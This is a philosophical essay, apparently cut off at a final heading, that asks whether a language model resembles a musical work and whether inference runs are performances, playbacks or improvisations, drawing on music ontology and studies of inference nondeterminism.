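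Letts also objects that Moruzzi uses "work" for two things, which makes ordinary sentences confusing. Someone might say that "Don't Know Why" is a great work but that Norah Jones's performance of it at the Grammys was poor. If the performance is also the work, this person seems to have called the work both great and poor. De Jong agrees and drops the claim that each performance is a work. On De Jong's view, performances are only stages of the larger work, and hearing one gives partial knowledge of that work. This makes the theory clearer but removes Moruzzi's main reason for preferring stages to fusions.

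De Jong's other large change is to put similarity first. Jesse Harris released "Don't Know Why" in 1999, Jones made her famous recording in 2002, and the guitarist Pat Metheny later recorded an instrumental version. De Jong argues that only Metheny knows how far the earlier versions influenced him, so listeners have to decide whether his version is similar enough to theirs. What counts as similar enough depends on the genre and can change over time. Jazz listeners expect more variation than classical listeners, and de Jong thinks Moruzzi relied too much on the classical habit of deferring to the composer.

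The argument for putting similarity first is much weaker for models. Influence on a guitarist is hard to trace, but a server's records can show which file it loaded, and a checksum can show whether that file matches the original. If similarity always came first, another company's model, trained to imitate Llama 3 70B, might count as Llama 3 70B once the imitation was good enough. That would matter to anyone investigating where the model's answers came from, though it might not matter to users who only want similar answers.

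### A model that has never run

During training, a forward pass comes before each adjustment of the weights. Every version except the last has therefore processed some text, but no machine has yet run the weights from the last adjustment. Developers normally test these weights straight away, but a company could instead save the file, go bankrupt and switch everything off before running them.

A model that has never run does not exist if models are fusions of runs, and is the same empty class as every other such model if they are classes of runs. Theories that count copies avoid this problem, because the model's file exists. Moruzzi would call the model a work *in potentia*, or potential work, like a symphony that nobody has performed. Letts objects that people date a symphony written in 1948 to that year, even if it was first performed in 1949. De Jong replies that this is only a convention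 of classical music, and that other kinds of music date works differently.

Moruzzi concludes that a composer who hears a piece in the mind has not yet performed it, partly because nobody else can hear it. Nobody could run a language model mentally, so there is no equivalent question for models.

Moruzzi argues that a composition is not yet a work by comparing it with the leaflet that comes with a flat-pack table. We need the leaflet to build the table, but we can't use it as a table. A weight file is more like the tabletop and legs, because the machine uses its numbers at every step of every run. If a thief copied the file before anyone had run it, most people would say the thief had stolen a model.

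The second-last version of the model did run, and it differs from the final one by a single small adjustment. If the two count as the same model, then the model has run. But if no adjustment ever gives a new model, the final model is also the same as the random weights at the start of training. Goodman would say that every adjustment that changes the weights gives a new model, so the final one has never run. Someone who thinks "the same model" is vague can say that the model ran late in training but not on the first day.

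A clearer example is a model that engineers make by averaging the weights of two others. If they save it but never load it, neither it nor any earlier version of it has run. It still seems to be a model, which is a good reason for a nominalist to count copies as well as runs.

### Talking about models as a useful fiction

Kania thinks nominalists should stop looking for something concrete to call the work. People talk about musical works as if they were abstract things that composers create, not fusions of performances. Some nominalists, called eliminativists, therefore say that musical works don't exist and that we should stop talking about them. Kania points out that eliminativists may agree with Caplan and Matheson about which concrete things exist and disagree only about whether to call any of them a work.

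Kania recommends that nominalists adopt *fictionalism*, the view that musical works don't exist but we should keep talking as if they did, because this talk is part of musical practices that we value. Kania imagines an Oracle of Philosophy telling us that there are no musical works. Even then, hardly anyone would stop talking about symphonies. Nominalists who believe in concrete works can reply that fictionalism only appears to agree with ordinary musicians, who think they are talking about real things.

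Kania isn't convinced that nominalism is true. Nominalists about music usually mention the puzzle of how anyone could create an abstract object, then move on to their own theories. They seldom argue for the general claim that there are no abstract objects, though Kania thinks their case depends on it.

Engineers would also go on talking about Llama 3 70B if the Oracle told them that only files, machines and runs existed. But Kania discusses an objection to fictionalism from R. M. Sainsbury. Some philosophers treat talk of possible worlds as a fiction that helps us discover what is possible, and Sainsbury objects that we can't choose the right fiction unless we already know what is possible. Kania replies that talk about musical works avoids this objection because its value doesn't lie in discovering truths. Fictionalism about models is harder to defend in this way.

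People often talk about models to discover truths. A tester who reports that a model refused 99 out of 100 dangerous requests wants people to draw conclusions about runs that haven't happened yet. A reassuring story in which the model always refuses could get someone hurt. Fictionalists could answer that the right story is the one that predicts runs correctly. This would be close to Hartry Field's view that numbers don't exist but talking about them makes it easier to reason about the physical world.

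People who treat the model as a fiction would still have to explain why the test runs help predict later ones. The obvious explanation is that the machines use exact copies of the same weights in both. The machines and copies are concrete things, so a nominalist who identifies the model with its copies and runs can give the same explanation without treating the model as a fiction.

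## Testing whether a run is a performance of the model

Platonists, creationists and nominalists disagree about what a symphony is, but they all accept that orchestras perform it. It is much less clear that a computer performs a language model by running it. People also hear symphonies from disc players, which hardly anyone would call performers.

### Three conditions for performing a work

Stephen Davies set out the usual conditions in *Musical Works and Performances* (2001). Derksen and Hick (2009), in *Performance Hero*, quote them to decide whether people who play the video game *Guitar Hero* perform the songs in it. The conditions are:

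1. The sounds match the work closely enough for a listener to make it out, "however dimly".
2. The performers intend to follow the instructions for the work.
3. An unbroken causal chain connects the sounds to the work. It leads back from the sounds to the performers' actions and intentions, then to the notation in front of them, and finally, through accurate copying, to the composer's score.

The first condition allows for wrong notes, which Goodman's theory doesn't. The second is easy to meet. Davies imagines a trumpeter with mislabelled sheet music who thinks she is playing a piece by Henry Purcell when it is really by Jeremiah Clarke. She has still performed Clarke's piece, because she meant to play those notes as instructed. But Kania (2008), in *New Waves in Musical Ontology*, points out that if wishing to perform a piece were enough, people who can't play Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*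 could perform it.

The third condition rules out coincidences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art, performing* (1998) gives the example of a gust of wind that happens to sound exactly like a Beethoven symphony but is not a performance of it.

### The causal link

An inference run also has a causal chain, from the developers' file to the weights in the machine's memory to the reply. A program that strings random words together and happens to produce the same reply has no such chain, like the gust of wind.

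Davies's chain also includes the performer's intentions, and a run may have no such link. Derksen and Hick argue that his chain is only one way to meet the condition. For example, a pianist who plays from memory adds a link. In *Guitar Hero* the chain splits, because the sounds depend on both a band's earlier recording and the buttons the player presses. Derksen and Hick think it is enough that nothing breaks the connection between the composer's work and the sounds.

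If they are right, runs easily meet the causal condition. But playing a CD also meets it and matches the work very closely, yet it isn't a performance. Whether a run is a performance therefore has to depend on something else.

### What a run has to match

To apply the matching condition, we need to know what the model prescribes. The best candidate is the probabilities it assigns, such as 0.6 for "play" after "The orchestra began to". The model can't prescribe particular words, because it fixes none until a prompt arrives, and even then it gives some probability to nearly every possible reply. A correct run matches the probabilities except for rounding, which is a closer match than any orchestra achieves with a score.

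But users see only the words, and Davies's condition is about what an audience can make out. The reply "Paris" could have come from any chatbot. A longer reply gives more evidence, at least to someone who has the weight files and can compute how probable each model makes it. Suppose model A wrote the reply, and gives its tokens probabilities that are on average 5 percent higher than model B does. For a reply of $T$ tokens,

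$$\frac{P_A(Y \mid X)}{P_B(Y \mid X)} = 1.05^{T}$$

If the ratio averages 1.05 per token (as a geometric mean), one token is hardly any evidence, but a 200-token reply is about 17,000 times as probable under A as under B. Either model could still have produced it, so this would not satisfy Goodman. Levinson, as Derksen and Hick report, asks only whether an informed and sensible listener could grasp which work the performer was attempting. A long reply might pass that test if the listener could use a computer to compare the probabilities. A short reply would fail it, as would a piano performance that stopped after one note.

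Davies distinguishes thick works, which fix a lot of detail, from thin ones, which fix little, to sort out which features of a performance come from the work and which from the performers. Joe Cocker's version of "With a Little Help from My Friends" at Woodstock differed from the Beatles' in style, instruments and length, and Davies treats it as a version of the thin song. Tribute bands that copy every detail of a recording are aiming at a thick work instead.

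A model is thick in that it fixes every number the machine should compute, but thin in that it fixes no words in advance. When a song is thin, the singer supplies the details it leaves open. In a run, the prompt and the random draw supply what the model leaves open, so the model's thinness is no reason to think that the machine is performing.

### Works for playback

Davies divides musical works into those for performance and those for playback. To make a work for playback, someone produces a master, such as a digital file, and others copy it. A device then decodes a copy. Nearly everything the listener hears belongs to the work, apart from faults such as tape hiss or the poor sound of cheap earbuds. Films are similar. *Art, performing* (2010), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that actors perform while making a film, but cinemas screen the finished film and nobody performs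 it.

Works for playback are older than sound recording. In 1917 Stravinsky wrote an *Étude* as a demonstration piece for the Aeolian Company's pianola, a player piano that strikes keys according to the holes in a moving paper roll. According to Davies, live musicians would have needed three pianos to play it.

A weight file is much like a pianola roll. People copy it exactly from a master, and a machine decodes it without anyone present having to understand it. Small rounding differences between processors are like the differences between loudspeakers.

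A piano roll contains all the notes in order, but a weight file contains no replies, so the machine has to go back to the weights for every new token. The most important difference is that the roll alone fixes the notes, while the weight file needs a prompt. The reply may also be a text that nobody has written before, but this matters less, because a composer could punch a roll by hand and the first sounding of the piece would then be a playback. A run is closer to a pianola's playback than to a pianist's performance, but the pianola would have to punch its own roll as it played, in response to a request from the audience.

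The line between performance and playback isn't perfectly sharp. Derksen and Hick discuss a slippery slope described by the philosopher Stan Godlovitch. If a guitarist can perform a piece for lute, then perhaps someone at a synthesizer can perform a piece for horn, and perhaps so can a preprogrammed synthesizer or a CD player. Godlovitch replies that performers earn credit by showing the skills a work demands, and that pressing "play" doesn't demand any. Derksen and Hick think *Guitar Hero* players can pass this test, since the hardest songs take a lot of practice.

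Chatbots produce things that are hard for people to produce, such as a good letter in French. If skill separates performing from playback, someone could argue that a run is a performance, but first we need to know who or what would be performing.

### The case for the running system as performer

The engineer who starts the server intends the machine to run those weights, but someone who presses "play" also intends the disc to play, without performing the music. The user wants an answer and may never have heard of weights. The remaining candidate for performer is the running system itself.

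The system might meet Davies's requirement, which is only for a low-level intention. It wouldn't have to know which model it was running, just as the trumpeter doesn't know whose piece she is playing. There is also some evidence of planning within a run. In the carrot experiment, Claude seemed to have "rabbit" ready before it began the rhyming line.

A performer doesn't need interpretive freedom either. Derksen and Hick point out that a second violinist in the London Philharmonic still performs despite having to accept the conductor's interpretation. Unusual physical means don't seem to matter much. Alvin Law, who was born without arms, plays the piano with his feet, and it would be strange to deny that he performs the pieces he plays.

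A defender of the pianola comparison might object mainly to the content of Claude's plan, which, if it was a plan, was to reach a rhyme. To perform the model, the system would have to intend to follow the weights, and the experiment gives no sign of that. A pianist can decide to ignore a score, but a running system can't ignore its weights, because they are part of what makes it the system it is. On this view, the weights are more like the connections in the pianist's brain, which make the playing possible but aren't a piece the pianist performs.

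A pianist who knows a sonata by heart also stores it in the brain's connections, but she learned it from a score or another performance and can check a doubtful passage against that source. If a fault in computer memory changes one of the model's weights, the running system ordinarily has no original to consult. Engineers find the error from outside by comparing checksums.

This reply leaves open whether running systems have any intentions. If they do, a system might well perform something in the prompt, such as a play the user asks it to act in. In that case the model would be the performer, as in one of the rival mappings, and the play would be the work, so the run still wouldn't be a performance of the model.

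### What the prompt changes

Borchert writes that a conventionally written piece of music "does not accept different inputs" and so doesn't produce different outputs, and that musicians who play it correctly play it in exactly the same way each time. Two orchestras can follow a score equally well at different tempos, so the claim about correct playing is too strong. But most scores have no place for the audience to add anything.

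"Happy Birthday" is an exception because the singers need a name, and Davies counts it as the same song whoever's birthday it is. Davies also compares scores to knitting patterns, which often leave the colour to the knitter and allow for the wearer's size, so a small blue sweater and a large red one can come from the same pattern. Something can therefore take an input and still be a single, repeatable work.

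A run is hard to call a performance of the model because a prompt can change so much of the output. "Happy Birthday" keeps its tune and nearly all of its words when the name changes, but a model given a new prompt may produce a tax form instead of a sonnet. Outputs that different would not normally count as performances of the same work.

### Models as interactive works

Some works depend on their audience much more than "Happy Birthday" does. *Digitally Interactive Works and Video Games* (Moser 2017) discusses philosophers' attempts to define such works. Dominic Lopes calls a work of art interactive if it prescribes that its users' actions "help generate its display". The display is the pattern that people attend to when they appreciate the work, such as the images and sounds of a video game. Another interactive work is *The Telegarden* (1995–2004), a small garden with a robot arm that people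 could control over the internet.

If we ignore whether it is art, a chatbot fits this definition well. Its developers intend for people to type messages, and those messages help generate the conversation.

Berys Gaut's definition of an interactive work requires the work to authorise what its audience does. Knocking over Donatello's *David* changes how the statue looks but doesn't make it interactive. Shanahan's conversation with Claude began with a jailbreak, which the developers presumably hadn't authorised, so on Gaut's definition it is a doubtful instance of the chatbot as an interactive work. But it is a proper run of the model, since the machine computed the right function. The chatbot and the function therefore have different criteria for a proper instance.

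Lopes says that displays can vary either because a work has many separate displays or because one display goes through a succession of states, as *The Telegarden* does. Dominic Preston objects that Lopes gives no way to describe how the displays differ. Preston proposes that each possible set of structural and aesthetic properties is a *display type*. A painting has one display type and one display. A play may have one type and many displays, while *The Telegarden* has many types and one display. Many video games have many types and many displays, as a language model would.

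Preston also concludes that a work has all the properties that its displays could have. In many games the hero survives one playthrough and dies in another, and if the work had only the properties that all its displays share, there might be very little left to appreciate. Some of the work's properties become clear only after several playthroughs. For example, players of *The Walking Dead* make different choices and discover that death is inevitable.

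Preston's solution doesn't work well for language models. If a model had all the properties of its possible replies, almost all models with the same vocabulary would have the same properties, because models differ mainly in how probable they make each reply. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests is very different from one that refuses 60, even though each could refuse or comply on any given occasion. As with death in *The Walking Dead*, it takes many runs to see the difference.

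### Kania's argument that gamers don't perform

If a model is an interactive work, perhaps the user performs it. Kania (2018) argues in *Why Gamers are Not Performers* that people who play typical video games, even experts playing for an audience, don't perform them in the way that musicians perform a composition.

The argument draws on Lopes, Gaut and David Davies. According to Moser, David Davies holds that performers act with an intended audience in mind, even if it is only themselves, and that the audience's expectations guide what they do. Dancers and people moving a mattress both follow directions, but only the dancers are trying to meet artistic expectations.

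One way to reconstruct the argument from these ideas is:

1. To perform a work is to follow its instructions in order to present the work to an audience.
2. A typical video game gives players goals and limits, but doesn't instruct them to present it in a particular way.
3. Players usually act to win or to enjoy playing, and they are the game's audience themselves.
4. So players don't perform the game, even though their actions help to generate its display.

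*The Arts of Action* (Nguyen 2020) gives some support to the third premise. When we admire a musical performance, we admire something outside ourselves, but game players often admire their own decisions and movements, as rock climbers do when they find a graceful way up a wall.

The second premise is more open to doubt. Grant Tavinor argues that some players interpret a game much as performers do. In *The Wolf Among Us*, the player decides whether the main character is kind or rude. An actor makes similar decisions, but usually while delivering lines in an order that somebody else has fixed, whereas the player's decisions affect which lines are spoken. Some games fix more in advance than this one does, so the premise is plausible only for typical games, which is all Kania claims.

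The third premise seems false of people who stream their games to thousands of viewers. Kania answers that an exemplary playing may itself be a "performance-work" without being a performance of the game. This also helps to reconcile Kania with Derksen and Hick. Someone who plays Joe Satriani's "Satch Boogie" in *Guitar Hero* might be performing "Satch Boogie", which is a work for performance, without performing *Guitar Hero*.

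### Applying the argument to users and runs

The argument works well for users. A model doesn't contain instructions about what to type, and most users want a reply and aren't trying to present the model to anyone. Someone who demonstrates clever prompts on stage has an audience, but is in the same position as the streamer.

Some music combines a live performer with playback, such as Luigi Nono's *La fabbrica illuminata* (1964) for soprano and tape. Nobody has written a part for the user of a chatbot, as Nono did for the soprano, although a conversation with a chatbot may look similar to his piece, with the user as the soprano and the machine as the tape.

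The argument is harder to apply to the run itself. Its second premise is that a game leaves its players to decide what to do. That gives gamers too much freedom to count as performers. The machine has no freedom in its calculations, because the weights fix every number it computes, but the second violinist's case suggests that having little freedom doesn't rule out performing.

The third premise doesn't help much either. A reply has an intended audience, since the developers built the system to answer users, but that audience is interested in the answer, not the model.

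The first premise remains. The machine executes the weights, but it doesn't seem to follow them in order to present the model to anyone. If it has something like intentions, they are probably about the reply. This premise repeats the intention condition, so Kania's argument gives no independent reason to deny that runs are performances. Someone who already believes that running systems intend to follow their weights would reject the premise.

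### Five cases

A person could also compute a language model by hand, working through a forward pass with a pencil and printed weights, then rolling dice to choose the next token. Llama 3 70B would need roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications per token, which would take more than 4,400 years at one per second. At that rate, a toy model with 1,000 weights would take about half an hour per token.

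The person at the desk meets all three of Stephen Davies's conditions. The numbers match if the arithmetic is right, a causal chain leads back to the original weights, and the person intends to follow the instructions. The person doesn't need to understand what the weights do, just as the trumpeter didn't need to know about Clarke. Davies objects that Goodman's theory would accept a performance lasting years, because it ignores tempo markings. That is a good objection in music, but a model doesn't prescribe a tempo, so the person's slow pace doesn't matter.

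David Davies's condition is harder to meet. Someone who does the sums in front of a class to show how the model works has an audience in mind, but someone who only wants the next word is more like the people moving the mattress. So the three conditions may not be enough for a performance, although they do separate the person with the pencil from a server that computes the same numbers.

Replaying a run from a saved seed is the clearest example of playback, because the seed and the other inputs fix the text as a piano roll fixes the notes. A run that always takes the most likely token doesn't need a seed. An ordinary sampled run usually has one, but unless someone saves it, there is no guarantee of getting the same text again.

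| Case | Close enough match | Intention to follow the weights | Causal link | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run that always takes the likeliest token | Yes | No good evidence | Yes | Playback | Intention |
| A sampled run | Yes for the probabilities; less clear for the words | No good evidence | Yes | Closer to playback than to performance | Intention |
| The same model on another prompt | Yes for the function; no for the words | No good evidence | Yes | Another display of one interactive work, but not another performance | Matching decides whether it is the same work; intention rules out performance |
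| A run replayed from a saved seed | Yes, including the words | No good evidence | Yes | Playback | Intention |
| A person computing the model by hand | Yes, if the arithmetic is right | Yes | Yes | A performance on Stephen Davies's conditions; doubtful on David Davies's if there is no intended audience | Intention, then audience |

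## Comparing sampling randomness with interpretation, chance and improvisation

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, and in that respect its runs are more like concerts than like playings of a disc, which all sound much the same. Concerts can differ because a conductor wants a slower opening, because a composer has told the players to throw dice, or because a soloist makes up a passage on the spot. Which of these a run resembles depends on what makes runs vary.

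### How temperature changes the odds

At the end of the forward pass, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $z_i$ is its score, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

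Suppose the text so far is "The pianist began to", and the only candidates are "play" with a score of 2, "cry" with 1 and "laugh" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 first doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which makes "play" more likely and the other two less likely.

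| Temperature | "play" | "cry" | "laugh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how much more likely one candidate is than another, but never their order. "Play" is 2.7 times as likely as "cry" at a temperature of 1, but 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero. According to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), software usually handles that setting by taking the highest-scoring token every time.

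Suppose the random number for this step is 0.75. At a temperature of 1, "play" covers the range up to 0.67 and "cry" covers 0.67 to 0.91, so the draw gives "cry". At a temperature of 0.5, the same random number gives "play".

That one word changes every later step, since the model now computes new scores for the whole vocabulary from "The pianist began to cry". "Because" is now a likely next word and "Chopin" an unlikely one. Even if a second run with "play" gets the same random numbers from then on, it applies them to different probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

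### Prompts, draws and batches

Two runs can differ because their prompts differ, because their random draws differ, or because of small numerical differences in how the machine computes the probabilities.

Differences in the prompt are easy to overlook because the model's input includes more than the user's message. It may also contain the company's instructions, the current date or documents the software has looked up, so two users who type the same question may start runs with different inputs.

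The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, argues that rounding in a language model's calculations varies with the number of requests the server handles together. The software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster, so the rounding in one user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers used to blame the graphics processor for doing many calculations at once, believing that it added results in whatever order they finished. The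 paper argues that this doesn't happen when a language model runs. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was 0, which removes random draws, so all the replies should have been the same. Instead, there were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

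The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition had made the replies differ, though it comes from a single model and prompt.

### What later studies found

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities instead of the words. They ran each test question 50 times, in batches of up to 16 with other questions, on four models and four kinds of processor. Most probabilities hardly changed, but about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

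The temperature formula explains this pattern. If a token's score changes by a small amount $\delta$, its probability changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\delta$$

At a temperature of 1, a small rounding error $\delta$ in a token's logit changes the token's probability by about $0.25\,\delta$ if that probability is 0.5, but only about $0.01\,\delta$ if it is 0.99. Rounding therefore matters most when several tokens are plausible.

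Rounding differences also matter when the software draws at random. If the boundary between "play" and "cry" is at 0.665 and the random number is 0.66, the software picks "play". If a rounding difference moved the boundary down to 0.655, it would pick "cry", even with the same seed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that models that write out long reasoning before answering are especially vulnerable, since a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

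Batching isn't the only reason the same request can get different replies at a temperature of 0. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests at that temperature in which the server handled one request at a time. When the server didn't reuse stored keys and values from earlier requests, repeated runs matched in every token. When it did reuse them, its replies often differed from those it computed from scratch. For one small model, this happened in 37.4 percent of multi-step tasks, and in 82.5 percent with the weights rounded to about four bits. The differences weren't random, because the server gave the same replies again when the testers restored the same stored keys and values, which weren't part of the request.

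This complicates the case of a conversation that moves to another server, because small rounding differences between the old and new keys and values may be enough to change what the next reply says.

Companies could remove most of this variation, but their servers would run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, a program for serving models. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer also slowed down the ten others in its batch, and the server's total output fell by 56 percent. Exact repeatability is therefore used mostly for debugging and checking. DeepSeek, for example, uses it this way with its V4 model, according to *CoRun* (2026).

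### Recognising a run from its internal activity

Two runs of the same prompt might have something in common in the model's internal activity, even if their words differ. Chen (2026) tested this in *Lingtai* with a small open model that writes code. At each token, Chen compared the network's internal activity with its activity for 161 programming concepts, producing a list of 161 numbers. The lists for a whole run make up its trace. Chen stored the traces of 402 runs on programming problems, then checked how often a new trace was closest to the stored trace for the same problem.

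| Source of the new trace | Matched to the right stored run |
|---|---|
| An exact replay | 99.3% |
| The stored reply with 128 tokens replaced, typically a quarter of it | 74–77% |
| A fresh run of the same prompt | 7.4–8.5% |
| A run of a reworded prompt | 3.3% |
| An unrelated run | 0.1% |

A fresh run might have had a similar trace shifted by a few tokens. When Chen allowed for such shifts, the match rate for fresh runs rose to at most 12 to 16 percent, still far below the rates for altered replies.

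By this measure, the trace belongs much more to one particular execution than to the prompt. In music, by contrast, someone who knows one recording of Beethoven's Fifth will recognise the symphony when another orchestra plays it. Comparing the stored runs with the fresh ones is a little unfair, because the stored runs always took the most likely token while the fresh ones drew at random, and two correct programs for the same problem can look very different. Chen also ran this test on only one model, and only on code.

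The trace doesn't identify a single event in Ingarden's sense either. For Ingarden, a performance happens only once, but an exact replay on another day has practically the same trace as the original. The trace also doesn't depend on whether the model generated the text. Chen made the altered replies by editing stored ones and feeding them back in, and most still matched the original run.

### Interpretation and its reasons

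A conductor who slows down the opening of Beethoven's Fifth can argue that the four notes need weight, and a critic can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about the aim of such choices. Dodd argues that performers should above all show a deep understanding of the work, even if that sometimes means departing from the score. Kania replies that they should show their understanding by following the score, because the details of a piece are part of its meaning. Both assume that a performer's choice can be better or worse, depending on what it shows about the piece.

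The random number 0.75 contains no information about pianists. If a user asks the chatbot why the pianist began to cry, it may well output a sensible reason, such as bad news from home. But that answer comes from a later run, whose input contains the word "cry" but not the random number used to pick it. The reason may fit the story without having played any part in the draw.

The probabilities, however, depend on the sort of thing an interpreter would mention as a reason. If the story had already mentioned a death in the pianist's family, "cry" would have had a higher probability. Human choices are also partly arbitrary. A pianist may have a good reason to slow down but none for choosing 92 beats per minute over 93, and the slower tempo is still an interpretation.

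This defence works best when the candidates mean nearly the same thing, as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" do, and is much weaker when the draw decides whether the pianist plays or cries. A conductor who tossed a coin to choose between a fast and a slow opening would be giving up part of the job of interpreting, even if both tempos were reasonable.

### Dice and random glances

Some composers have left such decisions to chance. Science News' *Mozart's Melody Machine* describes a dice game that a Berlin publisher brought out in 1792 under Mozart's name, though most scholars doubt that he devised it. The player throws two dice for each bar of a 16-bar minuet and looks up the total in a table, which offers 11 versions of each bar. This gives $11^{16}$ sequences of totals, or about 46 quadrillion. The number of different pieces is smaller because many versions of the eighth and sixteenth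 bars are identical.

The sequences aren't equally likely. A total of 7 comes up in six of the 36 possible throws of two dice and a total of 2 in one, so sixteen sevens in a row are $6^{16}$, or about 2.8 trillion, times as likely as sixteen twos. The dice assign a probability to each version of a bar, as a model does to each token. Replacing the dice with a generator that makes all 11 totals equally likely would be like setting a very high temperature.

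But each throw is independent of the ones before it, so whoever devised the game had to make sure any version of the fifth bar could follow any version of the fourth. A language model whose probabilities ignored the earlier draws could easily produce "The pianist began to cry a Chopin nocturne".

The dice are also rolled before anyone plays the minuet. Cage likewise tossed the coins for *Music of Changes* before any performance, so every pianist gets the same notes. The closest counterpart in a language model is the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights, which helps determine the model once, before any run, whereas sampling happens again in each run.

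Karlheinz Stockhausen's *Klavierstück XI* (1956) is closer to sampling because chance enters during the performance. The score is one large sheet with 19 fragments of music. The pianist begins with whichever fragment catches the eye, then glances at the sheet again to find the next. Markings at the end of each fragment give the speed, loudness and touch for the next one. The piece ends when the pianist comes to any fragment for the third time.

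Like a run, a performance of *Klavierstück XI* has no fixed length, and what the pianist has just played affects what follows, but it affects only how the next fragment sounds, not which one it is. Stockhausen wrote out each fragment as a full passage, while most tokens are only words or parts of words. The pianist's glance isn't necessarily random. A pianist might pick a fragment because it would make a good ending, which would be an interpretive choice even though no listener could tell. Whether a selection is chance therefore depends on how it was made, not on how the result sounds. The draw of a token is clearly chance by this test.

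Two pianists can play the fragments of *Klavierstück XI* in different orders and both perform the same work correctly, so random variation alone doesn't prevent many runs from being instances of one thing. Batching is comparable to the cold in the Viennese theatre where Beethoven's Fifth was first performed. The cold would have made the wind instruments go flat, which nobody chose and a heated hall would have prevented.

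### Improvisation and whether it needs a work

In 1747 Frederick the Great gave Bach a theme and asked him to improvise a fugue on it. Bach later based the *Musical Offering* on the same theme. A prompt is somewhat like the king's theme, because it provides a starting point and limits what can sensibly follow but leaves most of the result open.

*The Aliveness of Jazz* contrasts improvisation with playing guided by choices made beforehand. The two often mix. A jazz group usually starts from a known tune and improvises on its chords, and philosophers disagree about whether the group is performing a work.

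One option is that the tune is a thin work, like "Happy Birthday", which leaves the players a lot of room. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players may not have to play the melody and that many tunes share the same chords, so it is hard to say what makes a performance one of this tune rather than another. A second option is that each performance is a work in its own right, but then it is hard to see why a performance of the Fifth wouldn't also be a new work.

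Kania (2011), in *All play and no work*, accepts that jazz, like classical music and rock, has recognisable songs, live performances and recordings, but argues that people treat them differently in each tradition. He concludes that jazz has performances but no works, though he doesn't mean this as a criticism.

Dodd thinks arguments like this confuse what people value with what exists. Jazz audiences may care more about the solo than the tune, but the tune is still a work. *Jazz and Musical Works* takes the middle position that jazz musicians do perform works, but by "realization or staging", which follows different norms from classical performance.

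Free improvisation doesn't start from a tune. The best-known example is Keith Jarrett's 1975 solo piano concert in Cologne. Stephen Davies and Dodd agree that such playing doesn't instantiate a work. Davies says this is because the player isn't following a composer's instructions, and because neither the player nor the audience treats the result as a model for others to copy. Dodd says listeners value its immediacy rather than the possibility of repeating it.

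One objection is that a musician could improvise in the hope that others would play the result again. Jarrett eventually agreed to the publication of a transcription of the Cologne concert, and other pianists have since performed from it. Davies could answer that the music became a work only then. Dodd also allows that wind blowing through an empty house could produce a genuine token of a composed piece if it happened to make the right sounds. If nobody's intentions matter there, it isn't obvious why they should matter for Jarrett. Dodd can reply that whether a sound is a token of some type may depend only on how it sounds, while which types count as works depends on how people use them.

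### The case for calling a run an improvisation

It was hard to count runs as performances of the model, mainly because there was no good evidence that anything in the machine intended to follow the weights. But Kania requires an intention to follow a composer's instructions only for performances of a work, and a free improviser has no such instructions. A run could therefore be an improvisation even if it is not a performance of the model. The model would then correspond to the musician's skill rather than to a piece of music.

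The main argument for comparing sampling to improvisation is that each token depends on everything before it, including accidents. The pianist Herbie Hancock has often told of playing a plainly wrong chord in a concert with Miles Davis, who responded with notes that made the chord sound right. Similarly, when an unlikely draw gives "cry", the text that follows mentions a letter or a funeral, and the word soon seems to belong in the story. The dice minuet can't do this, because its later bars don't depend on the earlier ones.

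A run resembles an improvisation because the probabilities for the next token change as the text grows. Sampling randomness adds little to this resemblance and mostly introduces accidents. A run at a temperature of 0 has no random draws, yet each token still depends on the text so far.

A model's weights fix the probability of every token in every possible context, but that may not mean everything except the random draws is decided before a run. A jazz pianist also arrives with habits and training that make some responses much more likely than others. A complete description of how she would respond to every possible chord wouldn't be a list of decisions she had already made. The same could be true of the weights, which determine how the system will respond even though nobody has worked out the responses beforehand.

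A stronger objection is that Davis heard the wrong chord and decided what to do about it. The carrot experiment suggests that a run can contain something like a plan for the end of a line, but planning a rhyme is very different from noticing a mistake and making use of it. The model processes an improbable word in the same way as a probable one. It may produce a good continuation because its training data contain many texts in which writers made sense of unexpected turns. Whether that counts as responding depends on whether a running system can decide anything.

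### Replaying a seed

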